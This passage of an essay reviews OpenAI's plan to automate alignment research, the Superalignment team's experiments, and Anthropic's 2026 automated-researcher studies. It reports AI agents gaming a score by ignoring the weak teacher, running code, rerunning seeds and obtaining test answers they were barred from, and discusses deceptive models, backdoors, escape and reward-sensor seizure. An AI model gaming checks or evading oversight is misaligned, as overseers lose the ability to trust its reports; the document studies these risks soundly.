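The result also improves if more of the proposals are sound to begin with. If 100 of the 1,000 proposals were sound, the original reviewer would pass 90 sound ones and 45 unsound ones, so two-thirds of the approved proposals would be sound. An honest and competent AI therefore makes review much easier. Developers would like to rely on that, but they need some way to know that the AI is honest and competent.

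### Picking the best of a million

In March 2022, Leike asked what the best of a million AI-written alignment ideas would look like. A million attempts should contain some very good ideas, but also some unusually misleading ones. Suppose one proposal in 100,000 has a flaw that no reviewer can see and also looks better than any sound proposal. A set of 100 proposals has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing one like this, but a set of a million will contain about ten. A reviewer who chooses the most impressive of the million will therefore almost certainly choose a flawed one, even if the AI never meant to deceive anybody.

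This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable when people optimise for it. One commenter on the March proposal thought this was the main problem with handing alignment research to AI, and that Leike had ignored it. Leike later granted that optimising any measure of alignment research too hard will produce work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. He thought some measures would still be useful for a while. That is reasonable if organisations select from a modest number of attempts, but the attraction of AI research was that they could select from an enormous number.

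Another commenter made a counting argument. There might be 2^200 possible texts that look like promising alignment proposals, of which 2^100 are correct. A promising text picked at random would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct, which is effectively zero. Something other than a good appearance must therefore steer the AI towards correct proposals. The commenter thought developers could plausibly provide this, but not by selecting harder for appearance.

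The objection to the counting argument was that it applies just as well to human authors, who do sometimes write good proposals. The objector suggested imagining instead that people had delegated the work to sociopathic humans. The objector thought such an author would find it easier to trick the reader than to do the research in a short review, but that doing good work would quickly become easier in a long review with well-informed critics looking for holes. A defender of the argument answered that human authors can also examine their own thinking, and that an AI might find it easier to fake a line of reasoning people could follow than to think that way. The length and quality of the review therefore matter a lot, and they also determine how much of the time saved by automation goes into reviewing.

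### Judging the work and judging its author

A commenter on Leike's December post agreed that an AI's behaviour is usually easier to judge than to produce, but thought its motives were harder to judge. Judging motives may require people to understand the model's internals, and interpretability was not good enough for that. Bad motives also make behaviour harder to judge, because a hostile programmer, unlike a careless one, puts bugs where the reviewer is least likely to look.

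In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike gave examples of flaws that are hard to spot. Programs that play Go far better than any human can still lose to simple tricks that exploit their weaknesses. An AI doing alignment research might write the code for training another model. Training uses random numbers, and someone who controls them can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A reviewer who did not know this could read the code and miss the problem.

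Reviewers also couldn't start by running the code to see whether it works, as programmers normally do. If it might contain something that breaks out of its test environment, they would have to review it carefully first. Leike thought it might then be easier to rewrite the program than to find a hidden flaw in it. He mentioned Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's code how it will behave. Reviewers can still understand particular programs, especially simple ones, but they have no method that works on everything a hostile author might write.

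Leike replied to the commenter that motives do matter, and he thought a lot depended on where they came from. If a model gets its motives from its reward model, engineers can test the reward model extensively and perhaps partly interpret it. They can't do this if the model forms its own goals in some opaque way. Leike was optimistic about evaluating both reward models and behaviour. That still leaves the case MIRI worries about most, in which training produces a goal that the reward model did not contain.

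### Technical and philosophical work

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* starts from the observation that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. It is fairly easy to check whether a new training method reduces lying on a certain test. It is harder to tell whether the test measures honesty in a sense that will still matter for much smarter systems, because running the test again will not show this.

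In December 2022, a commenter asked Leike whether he also planned to automate philosophy, since alignment might depend on some of it. Leike said he was less optimistic about this than about automating technical research. He said that evaluating philosophy is often much harder, and that he was not sure it is always easier than producing it. He could more easily picture a "highly charismatic AI-written manifesto" that nobody could refute than false claims about mathematics or data that were equally hard to disprove.

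But he doubted that people had to solve many new philosophical problems to prevent the worst outcomes. He saw many questions about rational choice as part of making models capable, and thought people could decide later which AI systems deserve moral consideration.

The commenter was not reassured, because even a short list of problems could hold up the whole project, and AI systems might soon be arguing persuasively for their own rights whether or not people were ready. When someone asked for examples, the commenter gave a long list, including whether an AI should always defer to its user on ethics, how it could protect people from bad philosophical ideas, and which computations are conscious. The commenter most feared that automated philosophy would seem to work while people accepted persuasive but wrong arguments, and also feared that it would plainly fail, but only after AI had overtaken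 people at everything else. The commenter suggested training AI at the same time on every kind of reasoning that alignment research needs, so that developers would see early if philosophy was lagging.

Leike's concession also affects his argument that AI could help alignment more than capabilities. One of his examples was settling the field's basic concepts, which is close to philosophy, and people have few ways of testing the answers. The easiest tasks to check are in ordinary machine-learning research, which also helps capabilities. Some of the work most useful for alignment in particular would therefore have been the hardest to supervise under OpenAI's plan.

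One reader of the March proposal thought evaluation is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because people in those fields have exact definitions of what they study, while alignment researchers do not. Someone else replied that good definitions are also much easier to recognise than to invent. This has often been true in mathematics, but people recognise a good definition partly by using it for years, and AI developers may need an answer sooner.

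### Obfuscated arguments

Debate is a proposed form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. Proponents hope that an honest debater can always point out where a dishonest one has gone wrong. The obfuscated arguments problem is that sometimes it can't, even when it knows its opponent's conclusion is false.

In the standard example, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. The honest debater can run a quick statistical test that shows almost beyond doubt that the number is not prime, but the test does not identify any of its divisors. If the honest debater has to prove its case by naming a divisor, it may need far more computing power than it has, even though making the false claim took no effort. Similarly, an argument about alignment could be wrong somewhere without anyone being able to find the faulty step.

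Leike accepted that such tasks are counterexamples to his principle and that recursive reward modelling would not work well on them. He thought the example itself was easy to deal with, since an AI could explain how the statistical test works and people could accept its result as evidence. He thought a model with a reliable "intuition" that it cannot explain was a harder case. Such a model might write a program that works only if a certain number is prime, and be unable to give any reason for thinking it is. An assistant could point out the missing evidence, and people would throw the program away whether the model was right or was trying to slip in a bug.

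This policy is safe but can be inefficient. People might have to use a slower program, or do the task themselves, when the model could have done better. Leike thought that even a large loss of efficiency might be acceptable in alignment research. He also doubted that the problem was common, because his team had found so little sign of it. He expected the hardest obstacles to alignment to lie elsewhere.

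He described a case in which rejection would be harder to accept. An AI predicts biological processes extremely well but can't explain its predictions, and it designs a new drug. Trials on volunteers would miss side effects that take many years to appear, so nobody could be sure the drug was safe, even with help from an equally capable assistant.

Leike's answer works when reviewers notice that evidence is missing. It is less helpful against a long argument that seems complete but contains a hidden mistake. Reviewers could refuse to accept any argument that long, but they might then reject the research they most needed. The AI would still be safe, but it might no longer be useful enough to solve the problem.

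### Experiments with AI critics

OpenAI tested whether AI could help people evaluate work in two studies that Leike co-authored. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used summaries of short texts. The researchers collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages from stories, Wikipedia and other websites. Each question asked about one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They then trained models to write summaries and criticise them. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. Someone who has the passage can check that comment much faster than they can search the whole summary for mistakes.

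Most of the flaws that people found with the model's help came directly from its suggestions. The roughly 50 per cent improvement that encouraged Leike also held for flaws that other people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. This supports Leike's hope that AI help with evaluation can keep up as models improve. However, the gap that worried Leike, between the flaws a model can detect and those it points out, did not clearly shrink in larger models.

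A 50 per cent improvement is large for a first attempt, but most of the proposals approved in the worked example would still be unsound. When the AI aims to fool the reviewer, the reviewer catches half of the unsound proposals, and a 50 per cent improvement would raise that to three-quarters. About 248 unsound proposals would still pass along with the 9 sound ones, so the sound share would rise from 1.8 to only 3.5 per cent.

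Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), from the Superalignment team's scalable oversight group, tried the idea on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. To get difficult examples, they paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. They asked for bugs that an AI critic, which the contractors could practise on, missed at least one time in three. The same contractors then compared and rated critiques of the code without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

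CriticGPT caught substantially more of these planted bugs than human reviewers did, and the contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred model-written critiques 63 per cent of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes did not know the software involved. McAleese and colleagues noted that some people could surely beat the model, but that these reviewers were typical of the contractors whose judgements OpenAI used in training.

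The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. Most of this data came from non-coding tasks, so the critics' skill carried over to some extent. The finding supports Yudkowsky's complaint about human raters, since OpenAI had been training its models on some of those mistaken ratings.

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it invented fewer problems than the model did alone while catching a similar number of bugs, and they wrote more thorough reviews than people working without it. In the worked example, a false alarm does little harm if it only leads someone to reject a sound proposal, but it does more if it leads someone to change correct code, or if false alarms are so frequent that reviewers begin to ignore valid warnings.

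Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so newer critic models should find more flaws. But newer models also write work that is harder to check, so what matters is how the critics' ability compares with that difficulty. The studies also counted the flaws found, but a reviewer who finds more flaws may still approve work with a fatal one.

The planted bugs made the code study possible, but they also limit how far its results apply to alignment research. Contractors agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. On code without planted bugs, they agreed less, and critics trained on those comparisons did worse. Leike wanted to use deliberate flaws more widely, to measure whether each new form of assistance made people better judges. Researchers can plant errors in alignment papers too, but only errors of kinds they already understand.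 Yudkowsky expected a smarter system to make or exploit errors that nobody has thought of yet.

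## The Superalignment programme, 2023 to 2024

CriticGPT came out of a programme that OpenAI had announced a year earlier. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI said that its new Superalignment team would "build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence in stages. The company wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years, and it dedicated 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

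OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it had no way of controlling a superintelligent AI, and that RLHF would not scale to one. In a footnote, it added that other assumptions might also fail, including the assumption that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. The failure of that assumption was close to what MIRI feared. In another footnote, OpenAI wrote that to succeed, the team would have to convince the machine-learning and safety communities that it had solved the problem.

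The announcement did not repeat the 2022 plan's admission that the first useful models might already be too dangerous. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said a sentence to that effect would have raised his opinion of the plan.

Leike told AXRP that, of the four years, he wanted to use the time until mid-2025 to find out which techniques could align an automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. He wanted the researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026, which left about a year for it to help work out how to align superintelligence. If AI progress slowed and no model was good enough at research, the team would miss its deadline, but the problem would also be less urgent.

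OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the computing power it had available or on order by July 2023, so the share would shrink as the company bought more. If its computing power quadrupled in two years, the promised amount would fall from a fifth of the total to a twentieth. This limit was easy to miss, and a South China Morning Post headline referred simply to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike told the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the chips were for the alignment problem and not necessarily for his team, since other teams might do much of the large-scale work. He still thought it was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment. His team had about 20 people, and he doubted that it would pass 100 within the four years, because he meant to grow mainly by running more AI.

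### Training, checking and testing the checks

Leike accepted in his interview with 80,000 Hours that an honest model and a deceptive one look the same while people are watching, so he wanted to keep the methods for training a model separate from the methods for checking it. If developers train a model until it passes a test, they learn little from the result.

The pipeline starts with a training signal for research that people can't judge unaided. Scalable oversight is meant to catch mistakes in the work people inspect, by having AI assistants point out problems. But people would inspect only a sample. Leike had once planned to rely on that sample being typical of all the work, so that good results on the checked tasks would be evidence about the rest. By 2023 his team also wanted to know how a model behaves on tasks nobody can check, which it called generalization.

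If programmers reward a model for code in which they find no bugs, it may learn to avoid all bugs or only those that humans would find. Both lessons fit the feedback, and the aim of the generalization work was to make sure the model learned the one people intended. Leike said nobody could yet explain which lesson a model would learn. InstructGPT's training had carried over to other languages, but users could get around ChatGPT's refusal to help with crimes by asking it to play a role.

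Commenting on LessWrong, Christiano saw a dilemma in how to give this training signal. If people approve or reject an AI's proposed actions in advance, they lose much of the benefit of what the AI knows about consequences they can't foresee. If they reward it for results instead, a capable AI could get the highest reward by seizing the sensors or computers that measure them. Christiano thought neither problem was serious yet. He found it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before takeover became a significant risk, but he expected the risk to become large eventually.

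The next step, validation, has two parts. Robustness work searches automatically for situations in which a model misbehaves, to catch faults that ordinary use would rarely reveal. Automated interpretability searches the model's internals, to catch a model that behaves well in every test while planning something else. The team could not yet do this. It had used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 (small computing units, one of which responded to text about Canada). To test each explanation, it had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from the explanation alone. Most of the explanations were poor, and Leike thought that single neurons were probably the wrong thing to explain. He also warned against training a model to pass an interpretability test, since that would probably make the test useless.

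If a model passes every check, it may be honest or the checks may be bad. To test the checks, the team planned to train some models to be deceptive and see whether the checks caught them. The deception would be harmless. For example, a model might secretly try to run a particular line of code that does nothing. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand. He also wanted to see how much help a model needed before it could lie consistently. If it needed a lot, ordinary models were probably not close to lying consistently on their own.

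He also suggested that the team could train one automated researcher mainly with scalable oversight and another mainly with generalization methods, then have each check the other's answers. This would be valuable if the two made different mistakes.

Critics pointed out that the team could plant only the kinds of misalignment it had thought of. A model that developed a hidden aim during training might express it differently. If developers reject every model that fails their checks, any faults in the remaining models are the kind those checks miss. Deliberately misaligned models can show that a check is bad, but a check that catches all of them may still miss misalignment that arises unintentionally.

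### How the team would know it was failing

Yudkowsky publicly asked Leike how he would tell if the team was failing or progressing too slowly. Leike answered that the team would look at the data. It could measure progress on parts of its research roadmap, such as scalable oversight, and see how well the alignment of GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, went. It would also watch how quickly the technology developed. When someone asked whether GPT-5 would need superintelligence-level alignment, Leike said he didn't think so, but that GPT-5 would be more capable than GPT-4, so how well aligned it was would indicate whether the team was making progress.

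One critic called it fatal to measure progress on superintelligence this way. Some techniques may work only while a model is clever enough to carry them out but not clever enough to get round them, so they might work on GPT-5 and fail on a later model. Conversely, a technique needed for a superintelligence might not work on GPT-5 at all. Leike acknowledged this to 80,000 Hours. He still thought GPT-5 was a good testing ground, because a team that made no progress along the way would find it hard to argue that it was approaching its goal.

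The roadmap had a similar weakness. The team could improve its score for explaining neurons, for example, but a model produced that score by imitating human judgement, and Leike did not think anyone would get what they wanted just by optimising it. He repeatedly worried about whether he was measuring the right thing. The team could judge from the pace of the technology how much time it had left, but not whether its methods worked.

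Leike's reply was a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky's question about failure, since a badly behaved GPT-5 would have been clear evidence of trouble. But MIRI most feared a failure that looks like success, and good behaviour from GPT-5 could not rule that out.

Leike shared this fear to some extent. He told AXRP that he worried more about nobody knowing how aligned systems were than about systems not being aligned enough. He thought nobody would release a system that everyone agreed was misaligned. He was more afraid of a system that was probably fine, would earn a billion dollars a week if released, and still worried a few experts. The company might wait a week, only for the experts' tests to be inconclusive and the experts to ask for another week. His solution was better measurement, but that required tools the team had not yet built.

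Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, raised an objection much like MIRI's. He told Reuters that the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone put it to work on safety. "You have to solve alignment before you build human-level intelligence," he said, because otherwise, by default, people would not control it. Leike replied that alignment is not binary. He thought making a roughly human-level AI aligned enough to solve alignment was much easier than solving alignment once and for all.

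Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would make sure that the system was no more than human-level. This is a better question than his original objection, because Leike's reply depends on a system that is strong enough to be useful but weak enough for people to align. Training does not automatically stop at the level of a good researcher, and developers choose a model's size before they find out what it can do.

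Others doubted that OpenAI could pass alignment safely from one model to the next. One critic compared the chain of models to a game of telephone, in which each AI passes its flaws on to its successor and people are less able to notice them each time. A defender of the plan replied that a misaligned model would lie only about things people find hard to check. The defender added that a human-level model would struggle to keep its lies consistent across many copies of itself, so its developers could still get useful work from it and use that work to restore the lost alignment. That defence, too, works only if the model is around human level.

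### How capable and how dangerous the researcher would be

Leike told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to align a system about as smart as the smartest people doing alignment research. His team would not try to build such a system. He expected others to build one whether or not OpenAI did, and he saw his job as making it trustworthy enough to use. This was his answer to people who read the announcement as a disguised plan to build human-level AI. His team had tried to get help from GPT-4, including by training it on alignment data, but found that it was not smart enough to be of much use.

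A listener asked how OpenAI would verify a solution before Yudkowsky's "first critical try". Leike thought the listener was assuming too simple a picture, in which someone presses a button and the AI announces how to align superintelligence. He expected the automated researcher to begin by aligning only the next model, which he called GPT-N+1, while people examined and published the results. Smaller steps make a mistake at each step less likely, but one of those steps will still be the first critical try.

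Leike also denied that the automated researcher would need long-term goals. Its tasks could be short, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiments, and a general recipe could combine many of them into a project. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires understanding the big picture. Leike answered that developers could describe the broader aim in the instructions and reward the model as soon as a person judged its suggestion promising, without waiting years to see how the project turned out. He accepted that a model trained this way might be less capable than one rewarded for final results.

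A large project made up of short tasks still has a long-term goal, but under this arrangement the goal is in instructions that people wrote and can read. This is safer than training a model to form such goals itself. However, the safeguard again depends on people being able to recognise good research.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for 80,000 Hours, asked whether a model might find it easier to escape the company's control and make a biological weapon than to align AI. Leike was again unsure which abilities would come first. He said ordinary security could make escape harder, but at some point developers would have to show that a model was not trying to escape. He was "pretty optimistic" that models would do a lot of useful work before then.

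He had little evidence for his view, and nobody had evidence against it. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, could neither break out of OpenAI's systems nor do useful alignment research. Those are the two abilities that matter in MIRI's argument, and it was still unclear which one a better model would gain first.

Leike nonetheless said on AXRP that he gave some version of the plan an 85 per cent chance of aligning superintelligence, up from about 60 per cent a year before. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the team's chances at 15 per cent, though that was for success within four years. Leike's reasons were much the same as in December 2022, with more weight on the success of RLHF. If RLHF had failed, he said, he would have concluded that alignment was harder than he had thought. Christiano broadly agreed with Leike's arguments, but thought Leike was counting some results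 as good news when anyone should have expected them, and was not listing the disappointments.

He would still have worried if a model could detect many more flaws than it reported. He wanted to hear the best reasons the plan would fail, and said he would switch if someone showed him a better plan. He was not persuaded by theoretical arguments that alignment is impossible, because they depend on unconfirmed assumptions.

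It is harder to find a result that would have made him give up the approach. If GPT-5 was not smart enough to help, the team would try GPT-6. If automated research came too late, the team would probably carry on with the same work, since any progress would let people align more capable systems. These are sensible responses, but they mean disappointing results would mostly have delayed the programme. If capabilities ran far ahead of alignment, he wanted the team to publish its evidence and argue to all the leading laboratories that they should slow down. He noted that OpenAI's nonprofit board could block a model's release even if there was a commercial reason for it.

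### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), appeared in December 2023. It describes a way to use existing models to study how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a large one for the more capable AI.

In the experiment, the researchers train a small model on correct answers and then use it to label new examples, which it does with some mistakes. They train a large model on those labels, and a second copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it can do with perfect supervision. The first large model might copy the small model, mistakes included. Or it may already understand the task from pretraining, in which case the flawed labels only have to indicate which task people want done.

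Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result under weak supervision − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

For example, suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right and the large model gets 90 per cent when it trains on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 per cent when it trains on the weak supervisor's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, a PGR of 50 per cent. A PGR of zero means the large model did no better than the weak supervisor.

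The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. "GPT-2-level" refers to a small member of this family, not GPT-2. The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text, all turned into questions with two possible answers. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. The third used OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT, and the model had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. Reward models do this job, so the third task is the closest to real alignment work.

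| Task | PGR with plain training | Best legitimate improvement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to about 40% when the models were close in size | Intermediate models | Higher, especially for large students |
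| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings | Roughly 10 to 20 points higher |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, which Burns and colleagues did not think was obvious in advance. Their largest improvement came from a change to the training objective, or loss, which is the number that training tries to make small. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) sets it out in this form:

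loss = (1 − γ) × (mismatch with the weak label) + γ × (mismatch with the student's own best guess)

The weight γ starts at zero and rises during training, so the student learns at first from its supervisor's labels and then increasingly from its own predictions. Suppose the supervisor labels a film review negative, but the student predicts that it is probably positive. With γ at zero, training pushes the student's estimate that the review is positive towards 0 per cent. With γ at 0.75, training pushes that estimate towards 75 per cent, so the student still rates the review as probably positive.

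This works when the student's confident guesses are mostly right. It made results slightly worse when teacher and student were close in size, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data, according to *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's summary of the paper. Even with a PGR of 80 per cent, the student in the earlier example would get 16 answers in 100 wrong, compared with 10 under perfect supervision.

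Burns and colleagues tested a chain of models in which each model trained the next larger one. This was a small-scale version of the chain in Leike's 2022 proposal. It helped a good deal in chess, where training a much larger model directly from a small one failed. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on the ChatGPT preference task.

Burns and colleagues also looked at why students did better than their supervisors. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. But when the student was much more capable than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment raised PGR on the ChatGPT task by about 5 points. Combined with the extra training on conversations, it brought PGR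 to 30 or 40 per cent. Burns and colleagues called stopping this way cheating, because they needed the correct answers to know when to stop. People supervising a superhuman model won't have those answers, so they won't be able to calculate the PGR either.

A further test supports the idea that the knowledge was already in the model. The researchers trained a very simple classifier to read correct answers from the large model's internal activity, and it was right 72 per cent of the time on average. After they trained the large model on the weak labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78 per cent of the time. Fully training the large model on correct answers gave 82 per cent. Training on the flawed labels had made correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even where its own output was wrong.

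Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, future models will have learned how people think from vast amounts of human writing, so they may easily reproduce human errors, whereas the large models in the experiment had not learned to imitate small ones in this way. Second, people had already written about many of the test questions, so the large models' pretraining data probably included similar material. Knowledge beyond any human's would not be on the internet and might be harder to draw out. They partly checked this second problem by using an old image classifier to supervise a newer vision model that had been pretrained without labelled images, and the newer model still did much better than its supervisor.

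The paper gives Leike's case some support by showing that a supervisor can get good work out of a much more capable model, so people might not need to judge every piece of research correctly. It also counts against a simple version of Yudkowsky's argument about raters, in which a model trained on flawed ratings must learn the flaws. But his argument was about a model trained to get the highest possible ratings. Burns and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicted people's preferences but did not train another model to score highly on it, which they listed as future work.

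The experiment did not test MIRI's main fear. The large models had no incentive to conceal correct answers, and the supervisors' mistakes were unintentional and nobody was trying to exploit them. A model with its own aims might be able to give the right answer but instead give the one its supervisor expected. The results also did not suggest that OpenAI's existing methods would be enough. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and the weakest results came on the data OpenAI used to align ChatGPT.

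OpenAI released code for the experiments and offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI. Other researchers took up the method. The *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* paper extended it from choosing between answers to writing text, which Burns and colleagues had identified as a gap. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and Anthropic's automated researchers (2026) still started from the same three models and the same measure. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* proves that a strong model can learn from weaker feedback by drawing on knowledge it already has. The proof helps explain the effect, but it does not show whether a particular model will use its knowledge as developers intend.

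### The end of the team

Leike had pointed to OpenAI's board as a safeguard. In November 2023 the board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors lost their seats.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 plan, took over the company's alignment work but left for Anthropic that August.

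Leike explained his decision in a series of public posts. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and they had reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wrote that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not say that the research had failed or that he had lost faith in automating it.

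About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that the promised computing power never arrived. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its allocation never came close to 20 per cent. The promise was loosely worded, and Leike himself had said the chips were for the problem rather than for his team, but that doesn't explain why a team working on the problem could not get enough of them.

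Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. He says his team there researches how to align an automated alignment researcher, through scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and robustness to attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

The team ended before the first date on Leike's schedule and more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it never reached the tests he had described to Yudkowsky. Its collapse does not strengthen MIRI's technical argument or weaken Leike's, because it does not show that a human-level alignment researcher would be dangerous or impossible to align.

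The events do bear on whether a company would carry out the plan, which requires it to spend its chips on alignment and hold back the next model until the work is finished. OpenAI had promised the computing power but had not committed to holding back a model, although the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had asked for that commitment when the company announced the team. In 2023 Leike was "pretty confident" that he could get more than the promised 20 per cent if he had a good plan for using it, but Fortune reported that his team never came close to getting the 20 per cent.

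## Automated researchers built since, and what they show

At Anthropic, Leike got the kind of AI system his OpenAI team had lacked. By 2026, Claude could think up an experiment, write the code, run it and use the result to choose the next one. This let researchers begin to test three premises of his plan: that AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous (U is below D), that developers can align it well enough to use, and that people can check its work.

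*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains a model to fix a safety fault with very little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and weakness to certain jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Two larger experiments from Anthropic followed in April and August.

### Nine copies of Claude and one score

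In April, Wen and colleagues, including Leike, took up the problem that the Superalignment team had posed in 2023: how to train a strong model using only labels from a weak one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it in parallel. Each had its own closed-off computing environment, and they shared a forum for findings and a store of code. They sent predictions to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR), here on a scale from 0 to 1. The weak and strong models were both small, so a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

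Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The 0.97 overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit as many predictions as they liked and keep whatever scored best. A better test is to apply a finished method to a new subject. Anthropic reports that the best method reached 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made the code results worse. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The method raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had applied it badly, but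 also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

Some of the ideas were simple. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.68, trained the strong model first on the half of the labels its teacher was most confident in, then on all of them. Several other methods worked even though they took directions the authors had expected to fail. The agents did best when each began with a different, rather vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still got almost three times the human score. Making them follow a fixed sequence of steps hurt their results.

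Anthropic suggests that many cheap attempts might make up for a lack of "research taste", a researcher's feel for which ideas will work. This resembles Leike's 2022 question about the best of a million ideas. The approach works only if something can reliably pick out the good attempts, as the PGR server did here.

The experiment supports the premise that AI can be useful before it is dangerous, but only for problems with a single number to improve, like the one Wen and colleagues chose. Anthropic wrote that the result was "certainly not" a sign that models had become general-purpose alignment scientists.

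It also gives some support to Leike's claim that people can check such work. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They do not expect this to last if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work for reasons nobody can follow. Anthropic calls this "alien science". Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to keep their methods understandable.

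### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the maths task, one found that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others repeated the same training with different random seeds and kept the highest-scoring result, and some obtained test answers they were not supposed to see.

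The authors had not predicted any of this. They disqualified the entries they caught and tried to block the shortcuts, but the agents found new shortcuts.

The weak teacher in this experiment stands for people supervising an AI on questions they can't answer, and those people would have no test to run. Running a program is normally a sensible way to find out whether it works, but here it let the agents improve the number by removing the difficulty the number was meant to represent.

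This counts against the premise that developers can already align such a system well enough to let it work on a research problem unsupervised. The evidence on checking is mixed. The authors caught a good deal of gaming, but the experiment was small and they knew it very well, and nobody can count the gaming they missed.

### Ten measured alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave their agents ten problems instead of one. The agents tried to train small, openly available models out of faults such as deception, sycophancy, power seeking, inventing facts and revealing personal information. Public tests already existed for all of these faults.

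Four AI agents first surveyed the literature on a fault. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it for up to 48 hours. For every attempt, a copy wrote a short paper explaining its method before it saw any result, so that it could not change the explanation to fit. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code against the paper and the rules, which banned training on test questions and copying answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the copy trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

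The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 per cent on a test has closed half of its gap to 100 per cent. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. For three tests, this is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third would give an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to make progress on every test.

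According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues had kept back one test for each fault to check whether the models had really changed or had only learned to pass the other tests. The held-back test for power seeking used text-adventure games that the agents had never worked on. The top method beat the untrained model on the held-back test for all ten faults. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

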